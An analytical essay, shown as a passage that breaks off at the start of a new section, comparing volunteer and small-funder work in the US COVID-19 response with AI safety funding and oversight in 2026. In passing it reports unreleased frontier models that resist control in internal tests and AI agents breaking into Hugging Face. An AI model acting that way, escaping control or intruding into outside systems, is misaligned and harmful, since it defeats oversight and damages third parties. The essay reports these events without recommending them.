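# Do AI safety's bottlenecks resemble the gaps that small groups filled during COVID-19?

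## The two situations and how to compare them

COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020. In the months that followed, volunteers, small funders and university laboratories took on work that most Americans assumed their government would do. They paid for urgent research, counted cases across the country, pressed regulators to loosen rules and told people what precautions to take. Some started within days and had very little money.

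AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Like the pandemic response, it has small organisations working alongside very large ones. The pandemic seems to show that small groups can help by providing what big institutions are slow to provide. Whether this is also true in AI safety matters to anyone giving a modest grant or directing a small team. If it is, speed is worth paying for. Otherwise, a team of five could work hard for a year on a safety test that no AI company has any reason to run, when they might have done more good by lobbying a legislature.

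*Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022) argued that lessons from COVID could transfer to other large risks if the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, governments have some role, people can see at least part of the danger, and the general population takes some part. Kulveit and technicalities thought the lessons would be much less useful if an AI system broke out of control within hours. They also thought that people who worry about the long-term future were used to projects lasting years and had hardly developed the skills to act within days or weeks. AI in late 2026 meets most of these conditions, but they leave out ownership. Public bodies held most of what was missing in early 2020, whereas private companies hold much of what is missing in AI.

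### The United States in early 2020

Four parts of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the main jobs, and each was slow in a different way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked the disease and made the first test for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests anyone could use, and the Surgeon General advised the public alongside the CDC.

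The NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research and had $45.3 billion to spend in 2020. Yet *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (Balaguru, Dun and colleagues, 2022) found only six COVID-19 grants in the first three months of that year. On average, 151 days passed between the announcement of a funding call and the award, though this figure is rough because only 266 of the 1,108 grants could be matched to a call. That was still fast for the NIH, since the same step had taken 606 days in a sample of 20 grants from 2018 and 2019.

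Much of the delay came from the review schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* explains that proposals go through two stages of review, and that the committees for the first stage typically meet three times a year. A proposal therefore waits about four months before anyone formally reviews it, and the whole process takes roughly a year. The federation was campaigning for quicker grants, and it cited Fast Grants, a private fund that answered applicants within days, as proof that they were possible.

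Testing went wrong in a different way. The CDC assigned the design of its test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the laboratory had never been set up to manufacture anything and had no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 extra people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The CDC sent kits out before finishing its quality checks, and within days state and local public health laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work. The auditors said only that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure. They also credited the CDC with producing a working kit within two months of China's publication of the virus's genome.

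The episode suggests that small teams aren't quick by nature. One of the smallest teams in the COVID-19 response was inside the CDC, and it was short of the people and procedures it needed.

On 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application, the FDA gave the CDC's test an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unapproved medical product during an emergency. It authorized no other test until 29 February. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) attributes the delay partly to poor information. FDA staff dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that ran the tests, so they assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing. On 21 February the CDC told them the number was seven. Many laboratories also did not know that they could have applied for authorization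 of their own tests.

National figures were poor for much longer. In January 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that states' testing data were incomplete and inconsistent, which had made it harder to send supplies where people most needed them. Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) also reported that HHS had still not published a national testing strategy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wrote in *CDC and HHS Failed to Track COVID-19 Data* (2021) that federal officials relied on outside groups for basic counts of cases, tests and deaths for several months of 2020. The best known of these groups was the COVID Tracking Project, run largely by volunteers.

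Advice to the public changed late as well. In February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them, two reasons that are hard to reconcile. On 3 April the CDC reversed the advice, citing the wide spread of the virus and studies from February and March showing that people without symptoms could pass it on (Michigan Public, 2020). Adams later defended the change by saying "When we learn better, we do better" (Axios, *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy*, 2020). His defence is partly fair, since some of the evidence was new. But learning takes research, and only two of the 1,108 NIH grants that Balaguru and colleagues examined studied whether face masks work.

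### AI in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. Only a few companies, called frontier companies, train such models. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic is the easiest of the three to measure, because it has just sold shares to the public. On 19 November 2026 it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Both report a closing share price of about $97, so the two valuations must be based on different share counts. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Google can pay for its AI work out of one of the world's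 largest advertising businesses.

A company can't spend its valuation, so the $81 billion from Anthropic's share sale is a better guide to its resources. That is nearly twice what the NIH had available in 2020. In the pandemic, the institutions that outsiders tried to help or hurry had large budgets and slow procedures. Frontier companies have more money and move quickly, so speed alone gives outsiders less of an advantage over them.

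The public also can't use their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

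These accounts are anonymous, but some of what they describe has become public. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. When Mills asked the companies about the worries, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Outsiders who pay for the public version of a model are studying a weaker system than the one that frightens the staff.

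Four kinds of outsider try to influence what happens, and they depend on the companies to very different degrees. External evaluators are organisations that test a frontier company's models or review its safety claims, and they need its cooperation to do their best work. (A few have staff embedded in the companies.) Academics can do a good deal with published models, but they run short of computing power and can't see how the strongest systems behave. Advocates need the attention of legislators and journalists, which no company can withhold. Funders need only money and people worth funding. The biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, which a Facebook co-founder and his wife set up, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That total covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety,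 and is about a tenth of the size of Anthropic's share sale.

### Six terms

A *small actor* is a volunteer group, nonprofit, small funder or individual with no official authority and a much smaller budget than the institutions it tries to help or change. Parents who keep a school library open on Saturdays are small actors. The CDC's tiny laboratory was not one, because it belonged to an agency with official powers. Coefficient Giving is a small actor only in comparison with a trillion-dollar company.

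A *gap* is something useful that the responsible institution could provide but does not, or provides too late. For example, if a council owns a gritting lorry but leaves a hill icy until noon, a neighbour with a bag of salt can fill the gap.

A *bottleneck* is the shortage that most limits progress at a given time, so adding more of anything else helps little. If a pizzeria's only oven is always full, hiring more waiters won't help it serve more pizzas. If the owner buys a second oven, something else becomes the bottleneck, perhaps the person rolling the dough.

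Gaps and bottlenecks are easy to confuse, and much of the comparison between the pandemic and AI depends on distinguishing them. Many gaps are not bottlenecks, so filling them is useful but changes little. Some bottlenecks are also not gaps. The lack of a COVID vaccine in February 2020 was one, because no institution had a vaccine that it was failing to hand out. Likewise, according to the people Mills interviewed, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. If they are right, no company has a solution that it is failing to use, and a small actor would have to discover one, which takes more than acting promptly.

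*Agility* is the ability to decide and act in days or weeks where large institutions take months. For example, a food van can arrive on the morning a festival opens, while a supermarket chain would need a year to build a shop there.

*Leverage* is how much an actor changes the outcome relative to its own size and budget. A passer-by who sees smoke and phones the fire brigade may save a building with one minute's effort. Leverage often depends on what others can do, since the call would have achieved nothing without the brigade's engines. Likewise, an agile group has very little leverage if nobody acts on its requests.

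A *gatekeeper* is a company or public body that must give permission before anyone can do the work or use it, even if they already have the tools. The FDA was a gatekeeper for COVID-19 tests in 2020, and a frontier AI company is one for its unreleased models.

### Four questions

Cases as unlike as a face mask and a frontier model need some common measure. Four questions supply it:

1. Who holds the missing thing?
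2. Can an outsider make or obtain it without permission?
3. Does the holder want the gap filled?
4. Is the shortage one of speed or of scale?

Who the holder is affects how much anyone can learn and who has to be persuaded. Detailed accounts of the failed test kits exist because government auditors could interview the CDC's staff and read their emails. The account of the unreleased models comes from anonymous employees and company spokespeople, and an outsider trying to work out what is missing has to start from what they said.

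The question about permission is both whether a group can do the work without it and whether the rules allow that. Once China had published the genome of the virus, a competent laboratory could design a test by itself, so the obstacle was legal rather than technical. Reason's *How Techies Ignored the Bureaucrats and Helped the COVID-19 Response* recounts how doctors with a research project called the Seattle Flu Study designed a test and began using it without CDC approval. They found that the virus had been circulating in the city for weeks. An outsider who wants to examine an unreleased frontier model has no comparable public information to start from, and so can't begin the work without permission.

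Willingness is harder to judge, because a holder may have conflicting motives. FDA officials wanted more tests, and one told the HHS Office of Inspector General that reviewers stood by through weekends to handle requests. Yet according to Reason, the agency also made start-ups stop selling home tests and destroy their samples. A frontier company might welcome what outside testers find but still fear delays or bad publicity. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, which suggests that willingness can vary within a company.

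A small group can do something about a shortage of speed but usually not much about a shortage of scale. The NIH's problem was speed. It spent $2.2 billion on COVID-19 research in 2020, but nearly all of it after March, so a little money in the spring was worth a lot. Testing began as a problem of speed and soon became one of scale. By the third week of March, manufacturers working under the CDC's authorization had released more than 10 million tests, far more than any university laboratory could have produced. Because the problem can change from speed to scale within weeks, a group that was useful in February may have nothing to add by April.

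The comparison can only include documented cases, which favours successful volunteer projects. One that helped a president's advisers is more likely to be written about than one that was abandoned. Reason's article, from the first weeks of the pandemic, praises volunteers who were drawing up plans for cheap ventilators and an open-source test, before anyone could have known whether either would reach a patient. The record of the agencies probably overrepresents failures, because auditors look for them. Together, these biases may make small groups look better relative to large institutions than they were.

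## Research money: Fast Grants and the new AI fortunes

In early 2020, the shortage of research money was among the easiest for outsiders to fill. A donor doesn't need a licence to give a virologist $100,000, and one who decides in two days can help even if the NIH later spends forty times as much. AI safety is also partly funded by private gifts, but money may no longer be its main shortage, and much of the new money is in shares of a company whose models the recipients are supposed to examine.

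### Ten days from idea to launch

Fast Grants, a private fund for COVID-19 research, began with a five-minute call in March 2020. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), the callers were Patrick Collison, the billionaire head of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, became the third founder. The three later wrote in Future, an online magazine, that when they contacted leading scientists, they found that some of the world's best coronavirus researchers were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The founders opened applications about ten days after having the idea.

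The Mercatus Center, a research centre at Cowen's university, housed the fund and charged less than 3% for overheads. It already had systems for making quick grants because it ran an earlier programme called Emergent Ventures. Apart from the reviewers, the fund had four staff, who each worked a few hours a week once it was running.

Fast Grants did much of its screening through strict entry rules, which required applicants to run their own laboratory or research programme and already be working on COVID-19. According to *Fast Grants* (2020), a University of Utah Health notice to the university's scientists, projects should also be able to help within six months, and awards ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. The form took less than half an hour. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later. The entry rules favoured people who already had a university post,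 so they did not help a forecasting group that could not obtain $100,000 during the pandemic.

The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 within a week. The Optimist Daily (2020) reported that they closed the form in less than a week, after granting all of their first $12 million. They reopened in July with new donations. UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020) reported that they promised decisions within 14 days and at least $20 million in grants. They eventually received more than 6,000 applications, raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. Roughly one in 23 applications succeeded, and the limit was money rather than a shortage of applicants.

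Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the Fast Grants applications. An NIH proposal needs broad agreement among 10 to 20 people over three phases of review, but Fast Grants would pay for a project if one or two reviewers thought it very much worth funding. A rule like that lets through more odd ideas and more failures, but it also saves a lot of time. The founders estimated that each reviewer gave 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in all, which is four to eight minutes per application. A Nature news story, *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), stated that at least three reviewers read every application. That is hard to believe given how little time each application got, and the founders claimed it only for the applications they funded.

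The 48-hour promise did not always hold either. One Canadian paediatrician applied on 6 April 2020, received approval on 16 April and had the money on 20 April (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). Getting the money within two weeks of applying is still remarkably fast.

### How much faster than the NIH?

Balaguru and colleagues calculated that the NIH took an average of 151 days from call to award, with a median of 137 days. Individual awards took between 43 and 295 days. The quickest took about three times as long as Fast Grants needed to pay the Canadian recipient.

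These figures somewhat overstate Fast Grants' advantage. The NIH's time is measured from when it published a call, so it includes the weeks scientists spent writing proposals, while Fast Grants' time is measured from when an application arrived. The average NIH grant for COVID-19 in 2020 was also about $2 million, ten times the Fast Grants average, and an agency spending that much public money has good reason to check more carefully. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, told Nature that public funders have "a much lower tolerance for failure". The federal government was also already making quick grants. The National Science Foundation, a separate agency, had run a rapid-response programme since 1990, with a cap of $200,000 per grant and no lengthy outside review, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

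Even so, the difference in timing mattered. In the first three months of 2020, the NIH spent 0.04% of its annual budget, or about $18 million, on COVID-19 research. Fast Grants gave away two-thirds as much in less than a week of April. By the end of June, the NIH had spent about $500 million. Fast Grants had distributed $22 million to 127 projects by the middle of the year, according to *Fast Grants* by The Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors and was one of Fast Grants' backers. For a few weeks, a part-time staff of four was spending on something like the NIH's scale, but by summer Fast Grants was a small supplement to NIH funding.

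Some of the grants still paid for work that larger funders were neglecting. One supported SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale University. Others went to sequencing laboratories, and the founders said these helped to raise American surveillance of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. The largest went to a trial of existing drugs, which was run from McMaster University in Canada and tested 11 treatments. Borthwick reported the trial's finding that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%.

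Even when a project had funding, approval could still be a bottleneck, and no fund could grant it. The founders paid for several drug trials in the United States and were disappointed that very few took place, usually because universities' ethics boards and other internal committees delayed them.

### What the recipients told their funder

The most quoted evidence for Fast Grants is a survey that the founders sent to their own grant recipients. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The Nature story gave the second figure as 67% and reported 80 respondents. If the survey went to all 260 or so recipients, about three in ten answered.

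The respondents had reasons to be generous, since they were answering the people who had paid them, and Fast Grants had announced that it would give more money to promising projects. Scientists whose grants had led nowhere may also have been less likely to reply. Even if everyone answered honestly, 64% looks more like an upper estimate than a neutral one.

A bigger weakness is that the founders surveyed no comparison group. More than 5,000 applicants received nothing, and some of them presumably did the work anyway with other money. The claim that 64% of the funded projects depended on Fast Grants would look very doubtful if half of the rejected applicants did so, and strong if hardly any did. Because their software had recorded the reviewers' scores, the founders could have compared projects that just won a grant with projects that just missed one, which would have been far more informative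 than asking the winners.

Some outside evidence supports the survey. Berkeley's press office wrote in May 2020 that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals. John Bell, a cancer scientist in Ottawa, told Borthwick that he could not have used his cancer funding to work on a COVID-19 vaccine. But the national health research agency, a conventional funder, later supported both Bell's work and the Canadian paediatrician's study. For such projects, the quick grant let researchers start early and get some preliminary results.

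The founders accepted much of this. They wrote that most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere, that Fast Grants had not changed the date of the vaccines, and that "some quite important work was accelerated by perhaps six months". This is more modest than the 64% figure suggests, and more believable. Six months was a long time in 2020, and $50 million is a low price for that acceleration if even a few of the projects were important.

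Shahar Avin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, also questioned in the Nature story whether the results were as good as those from slower funding. The founders counted about 356 papers crediting Fast Grants, several of them highly cited. That shows the money reached productive scientists, but it doesn't answer Avin's question, because those scientists were already productive before they got the grants.

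### What AI safety's funders are short of

Nobody seems to have measured the speed of AI safety funding as Balaguru and colleagues measured the NIH's. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, has built *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources, but a study of delays would also need application dates. Published decision times are hard to find for Coefficient Giving, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes mostly small grants) and the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI).

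Astralis Foundation's recent call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, does state its timetable. It offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The foundation expected the first form to take under an hour, and promised a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, "perhaps much sooner". The eight-week target is less than half the NIH's median wait in 2020, but four times the wait in the second round of Fast Grants.

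AI safety has had something like Fast Grants of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives money, lets individual advisers make quick "speculation grants" on their own judgement, without waiting for its main round. Lightspeed Grants, which the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023, told applicants within two weeks whether they would get a grant. It has not returned, and one of the main obstacles was raising the money.

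By 2026 the larger funders were describing a different shortage, of people to found organisations and make grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new AI safety organisations, citing "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Fast Grants never had to advertise for founders, since thousands of laboratory heads with projects under way applied in its first week. In global health, Coefficient was also paying to create more grantmakers. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to new or growing funds, and the criteria included whether each could spend $100 million or more of other donors' money well. The same reasoning probably applies to AI safety, because the same AI fortunes are behind the expected surge in funding for both fields.

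Judgement is also scarce. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform from Lightcone Infrastructure, lets donors share evaluators and split the cost of a grant. It has already decided its first round. It is mainly useful to people who have money but lack the time or knowledge to choose grants. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

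All this comes from funders and intermediaries, who are more likely to notice a lack of good applicants than a fault in their own decisions. A researcher they rejected might say that money was available and the grantmakers were too cautious. Neither view can be proved without figures for how many strong proposals go unfunded. Still, funders who thought they had more good proposals than money would be unlikely to spend it on recruiting founders and setting up new funds.

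If they are right, copying Fast Grants would help AI safety less than it helped virology. Fast Grants could spend its money in days because decades of slower funding had already paid for the laboratories and trained the people in them. Its founders acknowledged something similar about the vaccines, which drew on a stabilised protein from NIH-funded research at the University of Texas at Austin before 2020. AI safety is a younger field with far fewer established teams. A 48-hour decision does not help if the right applicant does not yet exist, and a new organisation may need several years of dependable support before it can do anything quickly. Speed would still help an existing team facing a deadline, such as one that needs to pay for computing time before a company withdraws a model.

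### The money from Anthropic's flotation

Donors now expect sums far larger than anything in either field's past. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Olson expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Anthropic has now listed, but very little of the money can move yet.

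The money will come through three channels, which Canelakes (2026) describes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, using Anthropic's filings. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company that it wholly owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund has no timetable for spending any of it. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the announcement came as public reactions to AI were growing more negative, so Anthropic may have wanted to improve its public image as well as do good.

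About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. At $95 a share, employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion in shares. Most employees are subject to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for up to 180 days after the flotation, and many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, the money may stay in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

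The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. This is the least certain of the three. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The founders also haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Their lock-up can last longer than the staff's, up to 365 days, although some of their shares may become available after about 180.

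Adding the founders' pledges to the other two channels gives a total of almost $250 billion at the offer price. All of it is in shares, so the total changes with the market. Without the founders' pledges, the estimate fell by $12 billion between 19 and 23 November. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked grantmakers to consider the possibility that the leading AI companies lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude's estimate of the probability was 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. A fall of that size from the price on 23 November would leave the fund and the employee scheme with about $29 billion, still more than three times what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

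It is unknown how much will go to AI safety. Among the company's early gifts, Canelakes listed $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, beginning with a food bank and a winter shelter, and $40 million for Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A safety organisation that hires staff because of the $250 billion in pledges would be taking a considerable risk.

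### Scrutiny that depends on a share price

If the money does arrive, some of it would go to groups that test Anthropic's models, check its safety claims or lobby for laws to restrain it, and those groups would be better off when Anthropic's shares rose. Stan said independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding would rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Her example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI called in Redwood. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, which Cari Tuna set up with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

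Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. A funder with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI and lose from a harsh report on Anthropic, so this funding could make reports unfairly harsh as well as too lenient. There is no sign that either happened.

Cruder versions of the objection circulate too. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) accused METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, of being unable to afford Anthropic's failure. His financial claims are unverified, but the suspicion behind them will probably spread as the sums grow, and an evaluator is much less useful if the public distrusts its findings, even when they are correct.

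One critical report might lower Anthropic's share price slightly, and a fund holding those shares might then have slightly less to give to everyone, but an evaluator would be foolish to soften its findings for that reason alone. The likelier danger is bias in which groups get funded. Thousands of Anthropic employees could each give honestly to groups they respect, and those might be mostly groups that share their view of the company. People who want Anthropic to shut down would then struggle for money, even though nobody had tried to silence them. Having many donors gives some protection against pressure from a single one, but these donors have the same employer and hold the same stock.

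Careers create similar ties. Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, and led its research into the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and said he spoke only for himself. Moves like this are common in small fields, so getting rid of the shares would not by itself make the grantmakers independent.

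Defenders can reply that these ties have not kept critics quiet. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the flotation, among them a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is good evidence that people who care about AI safety will criticise Anthropic, but weaker evidence about groups that depend on Anthropic money, because protesters and people who have resigned have less to lose. The behaviour of evaluators is more relevant, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR has publicly questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports.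 But both examples date from before most of the new money was available.

Another reply is that donors can separate themselves from the shares. AsiaOne reported that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they don't personally profit from it. That addresses their private gain, but the charitable money still shrinks if the company does badly. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter, because funding could be less valuable if AI companies had collapsed. That is plausible if a crash means that AI progress has stopped, but less so if investors have lost money while the models remain in use.

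The donors to Fast Grants had no comparable stake in the research they funded. Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) listed many of them, including Elon Musk, the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the philanthropic funds of Mark Zuckerberg and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Most had made their fortunes in technology, so a virologist who discovered that the virus spread more easily than people thought had no reason to worry that the finding would reduce the fund's money. Some people objected to the donors' influence over science, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that neither Collison nor Schmidt's fund would disclose how much they had given to such projects. This secrecy was a minor fault in virology, but it would be a serious one in AI safety, where the public needs to know whether an evaluator's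 money depends on the company it is evaluating.

AI donors could come closer to the Fast Grants position by selling their shares, giving several years of funding at once in cash, and publishing the amounts. An evaluator with four years' salaries in the bank has little reason to watch the stock market. Most of Anthropic's staff cannot sell their shares before spring 2027, so until then even the donors who most want their money to be independent of the company have to keep it in its shares.

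## Missing data: the COVID Tracking Project and what AI developers keep secret

Any donor could fund a virologist, but information has to come from someone who already has it or can find it out. In March 2020 Americans did not know how many people had been tested for COVID-19 or how many of those tested had the virus. State health departments had already published most of the figures, though in scattered places and inconsistent formats, so volunteers could compile a national count without anyone's permission. Frontier AI companies publish much less about their own work, and volunteers cannot compile figures that were never released.

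### Two spreadsheets

On the evening of 4 March 2020, Robinson Meyer called Alexis Madrigal, a fellow writer at The Atlantic, alarmed that nobody could say how many tests the United States had carried out. The CDC had just stopped giving a national total, saying that states now did most of the testing, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Pandemic Tracking and the Future of Data*. The two men wrote a form letter, divided the states between them and spent the night searching health department websites and contacting officials, according to CJR, a journalism magazine. In their story, published on 6 March, they could confirm that 1,895 people had been tested, while federal officials were talking about the millions of tests they had distributed.

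Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had started Facebook's data team, was also keeping a spreadsheet. He knew Madrigal from college, and when he saw the story he emailed to ask whether the journalists had used his figures. They hadn't. Their spreadsheet covered a single day and was full of quotations from officials, while Hammerbacher's had counts for several consecutive days and notes on the oddities of each state's reporting. The three merged their work, using his version as the framework. BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void* reports that they expected to keep it going for a week or two, until the CDC published its own numbers, but Madrigal said "it just never happened."

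### Counting by hand

Every day, volunteers called checkers copied figures from state websites into the shared spreadsheet. They also watched press conferences and searched social media. Double-checkers then reviewed each number, and more experienced people settled the doubtful cases before the team published the day's update. In Hawaii, the lieutenant governor usually posted the hospital figures first on Twitter or Instagram. One afternoon in October 2020, the volunteers waited for him to finish an online conversation with Anthony Fauci and eventually found the numbers in his Instagram stories, which disappear after a day.

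Copying the states' numbers was easier than interpreting them, because some states counted people and others counted specimens, and laboratories commonly tested two specimens from each person. Suppose a state reported 9,000 specimens and 900 infected people. Dividing 900 by 9,000 suggests that 10% of those tested had the virus, but if everyone gave two specimens, the true figure is 20%. Hammerbacher halved the totals where he knew that a state counted specimens. Alaska did not say which it counted, and in mid-March Michigan was reporting only its positive results, so nobody could calculate a percentage for Michigan.

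States didn't even define "case" the same way. Some counted only infections that a laboratory had confirmed, while others added probable ones, and when the volunteers couldn't tell which a state was doing, they phoned to ask. Some health departments still received results by fax and typed them in later, which caused jumps in the count that didn't reflect sudden rises in infections. A program that copied numbers from a state's web page would also miss changes in what those numbers meant. In a talk at PyData, a conference for programmers, one of the project's developers said the team had not fully automated the collection because states had no consistent standards for reporting.

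In its first weeks the project had about 65 volunteers and no funding. By November 2020 it had 300 active volunteers and 30 paid staff, and was checking nearly 800 figures a day from the 50 states, five territories and Washington, D.C. The Atlantic gave it legal and technical help and passed on $1.42 million from charitable foundations, about as much as seven or eight average Fast Grants awards.

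### Who used the numbers

The COVID Tracking Project counted more than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories that cited its data. Members of Congress used the data in at least 11 letters demanding answers from officials and commercial laboratories. Two presidential administrations also used it, as did HHS, the CDC and the FDA. These are the project's own figures, but citations are easy to check. The federal use is remarkable because the project began as a way to embarrass the government into publishing data.

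The volunteers had assumed that the CDC had better numbers and was keeping them to itself. In spring 2020 they compared their totals with those Vice President Mike Pence read out at press conferences, and were pleased to find them very close. Then they noticed that the match was almost too good. The White House task force used the project's data, so Pence's totals may well have come from the volunteers themselves.

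In March the CDC's published total of tests was less than half the COVID Tracking Project's. In late spring the CDC set up a team of more than a dozen people to gather figures from state websites overnight and confirm them with the states in the morning, which was roughly what the project's volunteers had been doing since early March. Months later the CDC's public dashboard was still awkward to use. A visitor who clicked on Virginia was sent to the state health department's website, while the project's Virginia page listed new cases and patients in intensive care or on ventilators.

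By then the CDC was collecting most of what the project collected and a good deal more, but it released only some of it, leaving a gap that the volunteers filled. Ryan Panchadsaram, who advised the project and had been a technology official in the Obama White House, said of the agency, "They've got all the pipes". Paula Yoon, who ran the CDC's division for health data, blamed a shortage of resources and the difficulty of attracting skilled people to government.

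They also changed what the states published. They sent health departments a document explaining which figures to release, and in April 2020 began giving each state a letter grade for the quality of its data. At first 10 states earned an A or A+, and by November 40 states and territories did. Other journalists were also pressing the states, so the grades don't explain all of the improvement. It helped that many health officials wanted to publish more, though they lacked the staff to do it. Erin Kissane, the managing editor, said that the states' patchy reporting had become clearer after the volunteers asked.

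The volunteers could not supply figures that the states had never collected. Most states and territories did not develop a sound way of recording patients' race and ethnicity, so the project struggled to show which groups were suffering most. The Atlantic's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021), which project members wrote after a year of the work, describes the national data as a patchwork of 56 separate systems. The volunteers documented the inconsistencies between these systems but could not fix them.

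The project stopped its daily updates on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after its launch. *Why COVID Tracking Project will stop reporting data March 7*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that more than 400 people had contributed, some working over 300 shifts. Federal data had improved by then, and the founders thought the work belonged with federal agencies, which could see more than volunteers and could require states to report in the same way.

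### What outsiders can work out about AI companies

An equivalent project for AI would need to find out which models the companies have, how they trained them, what they use them for internally and what has gone wrong. Several groups already collect the public information about this, and some of their methods are similar to the COVID volunteers'.

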